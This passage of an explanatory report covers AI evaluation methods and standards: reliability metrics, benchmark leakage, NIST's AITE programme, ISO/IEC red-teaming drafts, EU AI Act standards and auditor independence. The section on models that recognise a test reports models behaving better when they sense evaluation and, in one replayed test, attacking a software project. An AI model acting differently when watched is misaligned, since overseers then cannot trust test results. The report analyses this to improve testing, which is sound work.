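pass^4 = 5 ÷ 15 ≈ 33%

Pass@4, the probability that at least one of four attempts succeeds, is useful to a programmer who can check all four and keep the best one. Pass^4, the probability that all four succeed, is closer to what matters for customers, who each get one reply.

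In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) applied these measures to easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 families of four similar questions and ran each question six times on each of 18 models. Their strictest measure is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four runs each, which requires 16 correct answers.

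| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are less than seven points apart on a single try but 29 points apart over 16 tries. The failures are again far from independent, since independent failures would give a score of only about 70% (0.978¹⁶). On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and half from questions that it got wrong in only some of them.

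Small changes in a question also affected whether models failed. Each family of questions had four versions that tested the same skill, but among the 12 best models, most families with any failures had them on only one version. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. A tester who had tried only one of the other three would have missed the problem almost entirely.

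About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, and more reasoning hardly helped with these. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its 16-try score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the effort setting. The results give the chain a reason to test photographs of damaged goods separately from written complaints.

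These figures don't estimate how often models fail at simple questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that had made at least one model fail during development. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did. The researchers didn't ask any person the same question six times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 92.4%. A second model reviewed the answers marked wrong and found about 3% of them possibly right, but the paper describes no similar review of answers marked right.

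Rabanser and colleagues measure reliability separately from accuracy. Their 12 metrics cover consistency, robustness, predictability (whether an agent's confidence matches its results) and safety. For consistency of outcomes, they calculate the success rate p for each task and average this quantity over all tasks:

(2p − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that settles each complaint in four of five runs scores 0.36. An agent that always settles the same 80% of complaints and never settles the other 20% has the same accuracy but scores 1. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so a buyer has to read the score alongside the accuracy.

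One robustness measure divides accuracy under changed conditions by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The changes include reworded instructions, tools that return errors, and data in a different format. If an agent's accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when customers phrase their complaints differently, it scores 0.9.

The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are, from 0.25 for minor ones to 1 for the worst:

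safety = 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity

Forty minor violations in 1,000 complaints give a safety score of 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. Ten violations of the most severe kind, such as sending customers' addresses to strangers, also give 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters, but the safety score is itself an average. They also report violations by severity, and a standard should require those counts.

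They ran 15 models five times on each task, using 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Most coped well when tools failed, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Newer models broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is the error the supermarket has to worry about.

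The newest models in that study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are now several releases old. The figures from Kelly and colleagues suggest faster progress since then, at least on easy questions. The 16-try score rose from 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for Fable 5.2. Part of the rise comes from higher accuracy, which Rabanser and colleagues try to separate out. Neither result shows how today's agents behave over a long conversation with a customer.

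Agents that act on the world raise two further concerns. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability (roughly, whether people can undo the damage) and governability (roughly, whether they can stay in control) to the four properties. The chain could test recoverability by having the agent issue 20 wrong refunds in a copy of the shop's system and timing how long staff take to reverse them.

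How reliable an agent must be also depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for staff. If the agent handles 1,000 complaints a week, it gets 100 wrong. If staff review each refund and catch 80% of the mistakes, 20 remain. A standard could therefore tie the acceptance criterion to the agent's autonomy, with a stricter limit for refunds the agent issues alone than for those staff approve.

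### Test questions that leak into training

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, where benchmark questions and answers often end up. If a model has seen 50 of 200 questions and gets all of those right, but only 60% of the rest, its score is:

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 60% = 70%

The buyer would expect 70% on new questions and get 60%. Developers may not know that it has happened.

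Evaluators can protect a test by keeping its questions private. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and withheld the rest. But if a model runs on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the private questions there and trust the developer not to keep them.

In July, NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme in which developers instead submit their models to be tested on unpublished data. An organisation gives NIST the dataset and a task, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. It publishes each model's scores with their uncertainty. The chain could in principle contribute old complaints and learn how leading models handle them, although NIST will at first accept very few new tests.

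NIST's AITE programme began with three tests and results from a single model. According to *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the tests concern image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually, but it has set no dates for the programme's later phases. NIST's *FAQs* caution against expecting a model to perform similarly on new data and tasks.

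Outside researchers could find the 24 faulty tasks in τ-bench because anyone can read them, but errors in a hidden test may go unnoticed for years. A programme like AITE should therefore have independent reviewers check its data under a confidentiality agreement. It should also limit how often a developer can submit, since a developer who enters 50 versions of a model and keeps the best result will benefit from luck, much like the chain with its 20 wordings.

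### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognise a question as a test even if it has never seen it before, for example because the invented customers write too neatly or every order number begins with 0000. It may then behave better than it would with real customers, as the earlier results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest. The UK AI Security Institute replayed a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. In October 2026 it reported that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested.

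The Network advises evaluators to report any case in which a model mentions that it may be in a test, and to discuss how this affects the result. It adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that researchers don't yet know how to measure this. A report could at least separate the conversations in which the model mentions a test from the rest. Suppose an agent mentions a test in 200 of 1,000 conversations and breaks no rules in those, but breaks a rule in 16 of the other 800. The overall rate is 1.6%, but the 2% rate in the other 800 is safer to plan with. Even 2% may be too low, because the agent may have recognised the test in some of those 800 without mentioning it.

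The chain can improve its tests by making them more realistic, for example by replaying real complaints, with the names changed, in a copy of its own software. It can also compare the agent's behaviour in the tests with its behaviour during the first weeks of supervised use. If the agent breaks a rule in 2% of test conversations and 5% of real ones, the test was too easy or too obviously a test, and the chain should use the 5% figure.

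### Red-teaming, text systems and human users

Two planned parts of the ISO/IEC 42119 series would address some of this testing. Part 7 is to give guidance on red-teaming for every type of AI system, including planning and carrying out exercises and reporting the findings, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*. SC 42 registered the project in April 2025, and in August 2026 DIN still listed it as an approved work item, which is an early stage.

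Part 8 concerns systems that take a written prompt and generate text. Singapore proposed it, focusing on benchmarking and red-teaming, as SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* reports. By June 2026 a working group had prepared a draft, according to ISO. The proposal, reproduced in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, limits red-teaming to attacks through prompts and excludes others, such as poisoning the training data. An agent that issues refunds does more than generate text, so part 8 may cover only its conversations.

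The proposal also rules out setting specific quantities, such as a minimum number of prompts. One number would hardly suit every system, but the number of prompts determines how low a failure rate a test can establish. If 50 random prompts from real use produce no failures, the rule of three shows only that the failure rate is below about 6%. With 5,000 prompts, that limit drops to about 0.06%. Part 8 could require testers to state the failure rate they want to rule out and calculate the number of prompts from it. For red-teaming, where attackers choose their prompts, the team's hours and skills would be more informative than the number of prompts.

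None of these tests measures what people achieve with the system. Uplift studies do, by comparing people who use AI with people who have only the usual means, such as an internet search. Suppose the chain randomly gives 100 of its staff an AI assistant and lets 100 others work as before. The first group settles 75% of difficult complaints and the second 60%. The uplift is 15 points, with a margin of:

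1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 100 + 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 100) ≈ 13 percentage points

Even with 200 people, the true benefit could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points. Such studies cost far more than a benchmark, and a new model may replace the one tested before the results are ready. On 24 November 2026 NIST published a draft on how to run these studies, SP 2400-801, and introduced it in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's current term for AI in general. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

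## Who writes the standards, and what makes anyone follow them?

NIST's drafts on benchmarks, documentation and uplift studies are not binding, and neither NIST nor ISO can punish a company that ignores a finished standard. A standard's force depends on who adopts it, which in the United States is usually a buyer or a regulator. In the EU, companies benefit under the AI Act from following certain standards.

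### From a NIST draft to an international standard

Once NIST submits a revised draft of its planned testing standard, the private-sector committee INCITS/AI decides whether to propose it to SC 42. If enough countries in SC 42 want the project, their experts rework the text together, and the countries comment and vote on later versions.

The ISO/IEC Directives, the rulebook the two organisations share, set two conditions for approving a draft international standard. At least two-thirds of the votes from participating members (the countries that have committed to taking part) must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. Abstentions don't count, and neither do votes against that give no technical reason. Suppose 24 participating members vote, 17 in favour and 7 against:

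In favour: 17 ÷ 24 ≈ 71%

Against: 7 ÷ 24 ≈ 29%

The draft fails, although more than two-thirds of the countries supported it. Persuading one of the seven to change its vote would be enough.

Each country, including the United States, has one vote, regardless of who wrote the first draft. Committees try to settle objections before a vote. Consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, and it doesn't require unanimity. A rule that several countries dislike, such as a minimum sample size, is easier to delete than to defend, which may be one reason general testing standards contain so little on sample sizes and acceptance criteria.

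A standard is voluntary until somebody requires it. A supermarket can write one into its contract, and a supplier that skips a required test is then in breach. A contract that cites only ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 would still need to set its own sample size and pass mark. A regulator can accept a standard as evidence, as the FDA does when a device maker declares conformity with one the agency recognises. An agency can also copy a standard into a regulation. Under a US law of 1995, federal agencies must use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own where practical.

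### The White House accord

The US government has also sought promises directly from large developers. On 29 September 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described in *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. According to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

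Internal controls are a company's own rules and checks, such as requiring the safety team to sign a form before anyone releases a model. An auditor can confirm that the team signed every form without learning whether the underlying tests were any good. As announced, the commitments therefore mainly cover how companies supervise themselves. They include no test method, metric or pass mark, although the January standards could still require companies to test before a release and keep the results.

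The dates are also awkward. The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the contracts may need rewriting in February.

### How European law uses standards

Since 1985 the EU has limited much of its product legislation to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. The AI Act follows this pattern. It requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, for example, without saying what level that is for a credit-scoring model. A standard gets from a request to legal effect in five steps:

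1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on particular subjects. For high-risk AI, the European Commission lists ten, including risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
2. A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, writes the drafts. National standards bodies appoint its experts, who come from more than 20 countries.
3. Each draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body. The national bodies then normally hold a formal vote.
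4. The Commission checks the finished text against the law and its own request.
5. If the text passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

Following a cited standard gives a presumption of conformity. Suppose a bank builds its own credit-scoring model. If it follows a cited standard on accuracy, it only has to show that it met each relevant clause, and the law then presumes that it met the matching requirements of the Act. An annex to the standard lists which clauses cover which requirements. If there is no such standard, or the bank uses another method, it has to persuade the authorities that its chosen metrics and limits were appropriate. Most companies will therefore probably prefer to use a standard.

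The European Commission takes part throughout. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, in reply to an inquiry that seven of its officials were following JTC 21 as non-voting observers. A year earlier, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together. Under the Commission's checklist for the final review, tests should be reproducible and wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices. Applied strictly, the checklist would rule out a robustness standard that let each laboratory choose how hard to attack a model.

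After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can object formally, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference. The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" if the standards prove inadequate, but in February it had no plans to.

None of this yet applies to general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them, according to *AI Act*, an overview by the European Parliament's research service. The Commission instead refers developers of these models to a code of practice. Following the code may help them comply, but it doesn't give them the presumption of conformity.

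### Late standards and new dates

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline. The Commission updated the request in June 2025. European Parliament Research gives the new deadline as August 2025, while *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), a presentation by the committee's secretariat, gives August 2026. Nearly all the standards were late by either date.

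The secretariat's explanation is believable. The standards were complicated and the first of their kind, agreement took time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. But the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, and companies would have had to meet them with almost no standards to follow.

European Union legislators postponed the compliance dates for high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, lists the delayed standards among the reasons compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

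The first standard came soon afterwards. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, on quality management, on 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

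The other standards were still in development on 21 October. The table gives the last reported stage of each draft. Most of this information comes from Danish Standards, which runs the committee's secretariat.

| Subject | Number | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in October 2026 |
| Computer vision | prEN 18281 | Enquiry finished; committee working through comments in July |
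| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry until 30 July |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry until 30 July |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry until 20 August |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | With the Commission in July; enquiry expected in September |
| Data quality | prEN 18284 | With the Commission in July; enquiry expected in September |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-4 and 18229-5 | Registered as separate projects in August |

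The standards for accuracy and robustness, the two subjects most closely related to model testing, are among the furthest behind. If they take another year, the bank will have only a few months to apply them before December 2027.

### What EN 18286 does not test

EN 18286 is a management standard for organisations that provide AI systems. It gives them a way to show that they meet Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning documented responsibilities and procedures for everything from design to reporting accidents. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect when it declares that it "changes everything".

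According to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's request requires the standard to cover examination, test and validation procedures before, during and after development, and how often to carry them out. In the public enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the clause on verification and validation took up about one page of 55. The draft had no normative references, which are other standards that a provider must apply to conform, so a provider could conform without using any particular standard on test methods.

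Suppose the bank's procedure is to test the model every quarter on 5,000 past loans and have a manager sign the report. An auditor can check that four signed reports exist for the year. If the bank set its own minimum at 70% accuracy and the model reached 71%, the procedure worked as written. The standard on accuracy, which would address whether 71% is good enough to decide who gets a loan, is missing. The presumption from EN 18286 applies only to the requirements it covers, so the bank would still have to justify the model's accuracy in some other way.

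The draft also defines quality as compliance with the law, unlike the general quality standard ISO 9001, which includes what customers expect. The difference matters because the Commission had already rejected an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for this purpose. It found that the standard used "risk" in a different sense from the Act and that its management system had a different overall aim. A risk to an organisation's objectives differs from a risk to the people its system affects. For example, wrongly refusing 200 good borrowers may cost a large bank very little, but some of the 200 may lose the chance to buy a home. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse much of its paperwork, but the certificate doesn't bring the presumption under Article 17.

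### Speed against consensus

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two exceptional measures adopted in October 2025 to make up for delays. A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the standard could skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version.

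According to CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), critics on the committee objected that fewer drafters and fewer steps would weaken consensus. CEN and CENELEC replied that the working groups would still see each draft and everyone could still comment at the enquiry.

The measure on comments is the more worrying of the two. Suppose a tester notices during the enquiry that a formula counts missed pedestrians as correct answers. If the formal vote is skipped, the wrong formula could be published in the standard and stay there until the next edition. The Commission could refuse to cite the standard, but only if its reviewers understood the problem. Such an error would mislead some buyers in an ordinary product standard, and in a cited one it would also give manufacturers a legal presumption of conformity for running the wrong test.

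But having no standard also does harm. A firm with ten employees cannot pay lawyers and statisticians to work out what "appropriate" accuracy means, as large companies can. A usable standard with a few faults might help the small firm more than a better one published two years later.

The shortcut has brought little visible benefit so far. CEN and CENELEC adopted it so that the standards would be available by the end of 2026, but in late October only EN 18286 was available, and it had gone through a formal vote anyway. The July law has since given the committee more time. The committee would do well to use some of it for formal votes, at least on the drafts that contain formulas and test methods.

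In October 2026 the Commission proposed a more lasting solution, a new regulation on standardisation with clearer deadlines, interim documents that companies could use before the full standard is ready, and common specifications as a fallback. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the Commission estimates the changes would cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. Even if the standards had taken four years from the first AI request, they would not have been ready until May 2027, nine months after the original date for the high-risk duties. Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed to the proposal.

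### Industry expertise and industry influence

Most people who know how to test models work for companies that sell them, and they know which rules would suit their employers. An expert whose firm makes overconfident models might sincerely argue that suppliers should choose their own bins when they calculate calibration error. The committee and the public can weigh that argument better if they know where the expert works.

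In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It argued that the Commission should publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents. It wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

The Commission defended industry's role, arguing that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes industry expertise and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. Members of the Commission's expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and applying the same rule to JTC 21 would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider. The Commission also cited a March 2025 survey of the committee's working groups, in which civil society, public authorities, academics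 and independent experts together made up more than half.

That survey is weaker evidence than it seems, because it relies on self-reporting and an "independent" may be a consultant with AI companies as clients. If 52 of 100 experts belonged to the non-industry groups but 15 of those were such consultants, industry's side would have 63 experts rather than 48. Outsiders can't check, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Even the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no information on affiliations. A headcount also doesn't show who has time to write the drafts.

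Other interest groups also take part. A body for small businesses leads the working group that wrote EN 18286, and trade unions lead the group on inclusiveness. The consumer association ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU gives the four official bodies for small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers a total of about €4.2 million a year, but that has to cover all their standards work, including on products such as toys and lifts.

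The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to use its powers to press those bodies for more transparency, and made several suggestions. Her finding concerns the Commission's conduct and doesn't settle whether large companies have too much influence in JTC 21, a private committee outside her remit.

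The Commission's argument about conflicts of interest is convincing against a ban on people with an interest in the outcome, which would leave almost no one to write the standards. Its reasons against publishing members' employers are much weaker, since publication would not have that effect. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct protects the identity of speakers, which may help people speak freely, but a list of members with their employers and main clients would not reveal who said what.

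### Standards behind a paywall

CEN and CENELEC's members sell standards, and the income helps pay for producing them. The charge is a minor nuisance when a standard covers screw threads, but it is harder to defend when a loan applicant has to pay to read a standard that helps determine whether a bank has treated them lawfully.

In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In March 2024 it ruled for the campaign groups Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, finding that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the harmonised standards they had requested. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, and its October proposal would create repositories where anyone could read them for free.

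The Commission argues that the ruling doesn't cover drafts, minutes or agendas, because a standard has no legal effect before citation. It also argues that releasing these documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman pointed out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court left the question open. The commercial argument is stronger for a nearly finished draft, which a company could use instead of buying the standard, than for an agenda, which nobody would pay for.

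Free access would cost the standards bodies some income, and someone would have to replace it. If the money came from membership fees, small organisations might drop out, and the committees would become less balanced. Public funding for the standards that support EU law would avoid this.

### When a formula decides a question of rights

The draft standard on bias shows why it matters who sits on a technical committee. Suppose the bank's model scores two groups of 1,000 applicants each. In group A, 900 would repay a loan, and in group B, 700 would. In both groups, the model refuses 10% of the people who would repay and approves 20% of those who would not.

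| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 810 | 630 |
| Approved, would not repay | 20 | 60 |
| Share of approved loans that fail | 20 ÷ 830 ≈ 2.4% | 60 ÷ 690 ≈ 8.7% |

The model satisfies one measure of fairness because good borrowers in both groups have the same chance of a loan, but it doesn't satisfy another because approved borrowers default at different rates in the two groups. To equalize the default rates, the bank would have to be stricter with group B, and would then refuse more of that group's good borrowers. No setting satisfies both measures unless the groups repay at the same overall rate or the model is perfect.

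A committee that makes one of these measures compulsory decides who bears the consequences of the model's mistakes. Statisticians can explain that choice, but they have no special authority to make it. The Commission answers that it controls the process before, during and after drafting, and that Parliament and the member states can object. These are real safeguards, but an objection made after a standard is cited comes late, because companies have already built their systems around it.

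The work would be better divided if the standard defined both measures and required companies to report them for each group, while legislators, regulators and courts decided which differences are acceptable. But small companies would again have no clear limit to follow until one of those bodies set it, and courts can take years.

### Who checks the checkers?

The supplier, the buyer or an independent body can check a product. For most standalone high-risk systems, including credit scoring, Article 43 of the AI Act lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring model can therefore use it without first showing its tests to an outsider, though authorities can ask for the evidence later.

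The rule for biometric systems is stricter, and gives companies another reason to follow standards. A provider that applies harmonised standards in full may assess its own systems. Otherwise it needs an outside assessor, called a notified body in EU law. A weak standard would do more damage here than elsewhere, because providers that followed it could also skip the independent check.

Accreditation bodies check outside assessors by examining whether a laboratory or auditor has competent staff, sound procedures and enough independence from its clients. In the EU, a 2008 regulation sets the requirements for accreditation, and in February 2026 the European Commission updated the harmonised standards that support it. ISO/IEC 17025 covers the competence of testing laboratories, and ISO/IEC 42006 covers bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001.

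Accreditation works best where there is an agreed method. An accreditor can check whether a laboratory weighs things correctly by sending it an object of known weight. Similarly, it could give every laboratory the same AI model with 20 planted faults, such as mislabelled test images or a weakness to dim light. If one laboratory finds 18 and another finds 9, buyers should know. But this would only test whether laboratories can find problems the accreditor has thought of, and a laboratory could learn to look for the usual ones.

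Auditors need independence from the companies they audit as well as competence. Most AI testing is done by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, argues that safety claims about AI rest entirely on such testing, which goes too far, since government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models. It proposes a US federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum benchmarks, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit.

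The assignment is the most useful part. Suppose there are five auditors. Four of them pass 20% of unsafe systems, and the fifth is lenient and passes 90%. If companies can choose, those with unsafe systems will go to the lenient one, and 90% of those systems will pass. If the clearinghouse assigns auditors at random, the share is:

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 90% = 34%

Random assignment also removes the incentive to be lenient, because leniency no longer wins an auditor business. But the clearinghouse would need to match specialists to jobs, since an auditor who is good at testing chatbots may know nothing about medical images.

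The scheme is voluntary, so companies with the most to hide can stay away unless buyers or insurers insist on an audit. Garcia and Siegel Singh themselves warn that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. A clearinghouse under direct government oversight could face the same pressure, so the rules for assigning auditors would have to be public and hard to change. The scheme would also need shared standards, because two honest auditors can reach opposite verdicts on the same model if one requires 95% accuracy and the other 90%.

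Congress would probably take years to set up a clearinghouse, but the six companies in the White House accord must hire their auditors by 31 December. The first audits under the accord will therefore almost certainly come from firms that the companies choose and pay.
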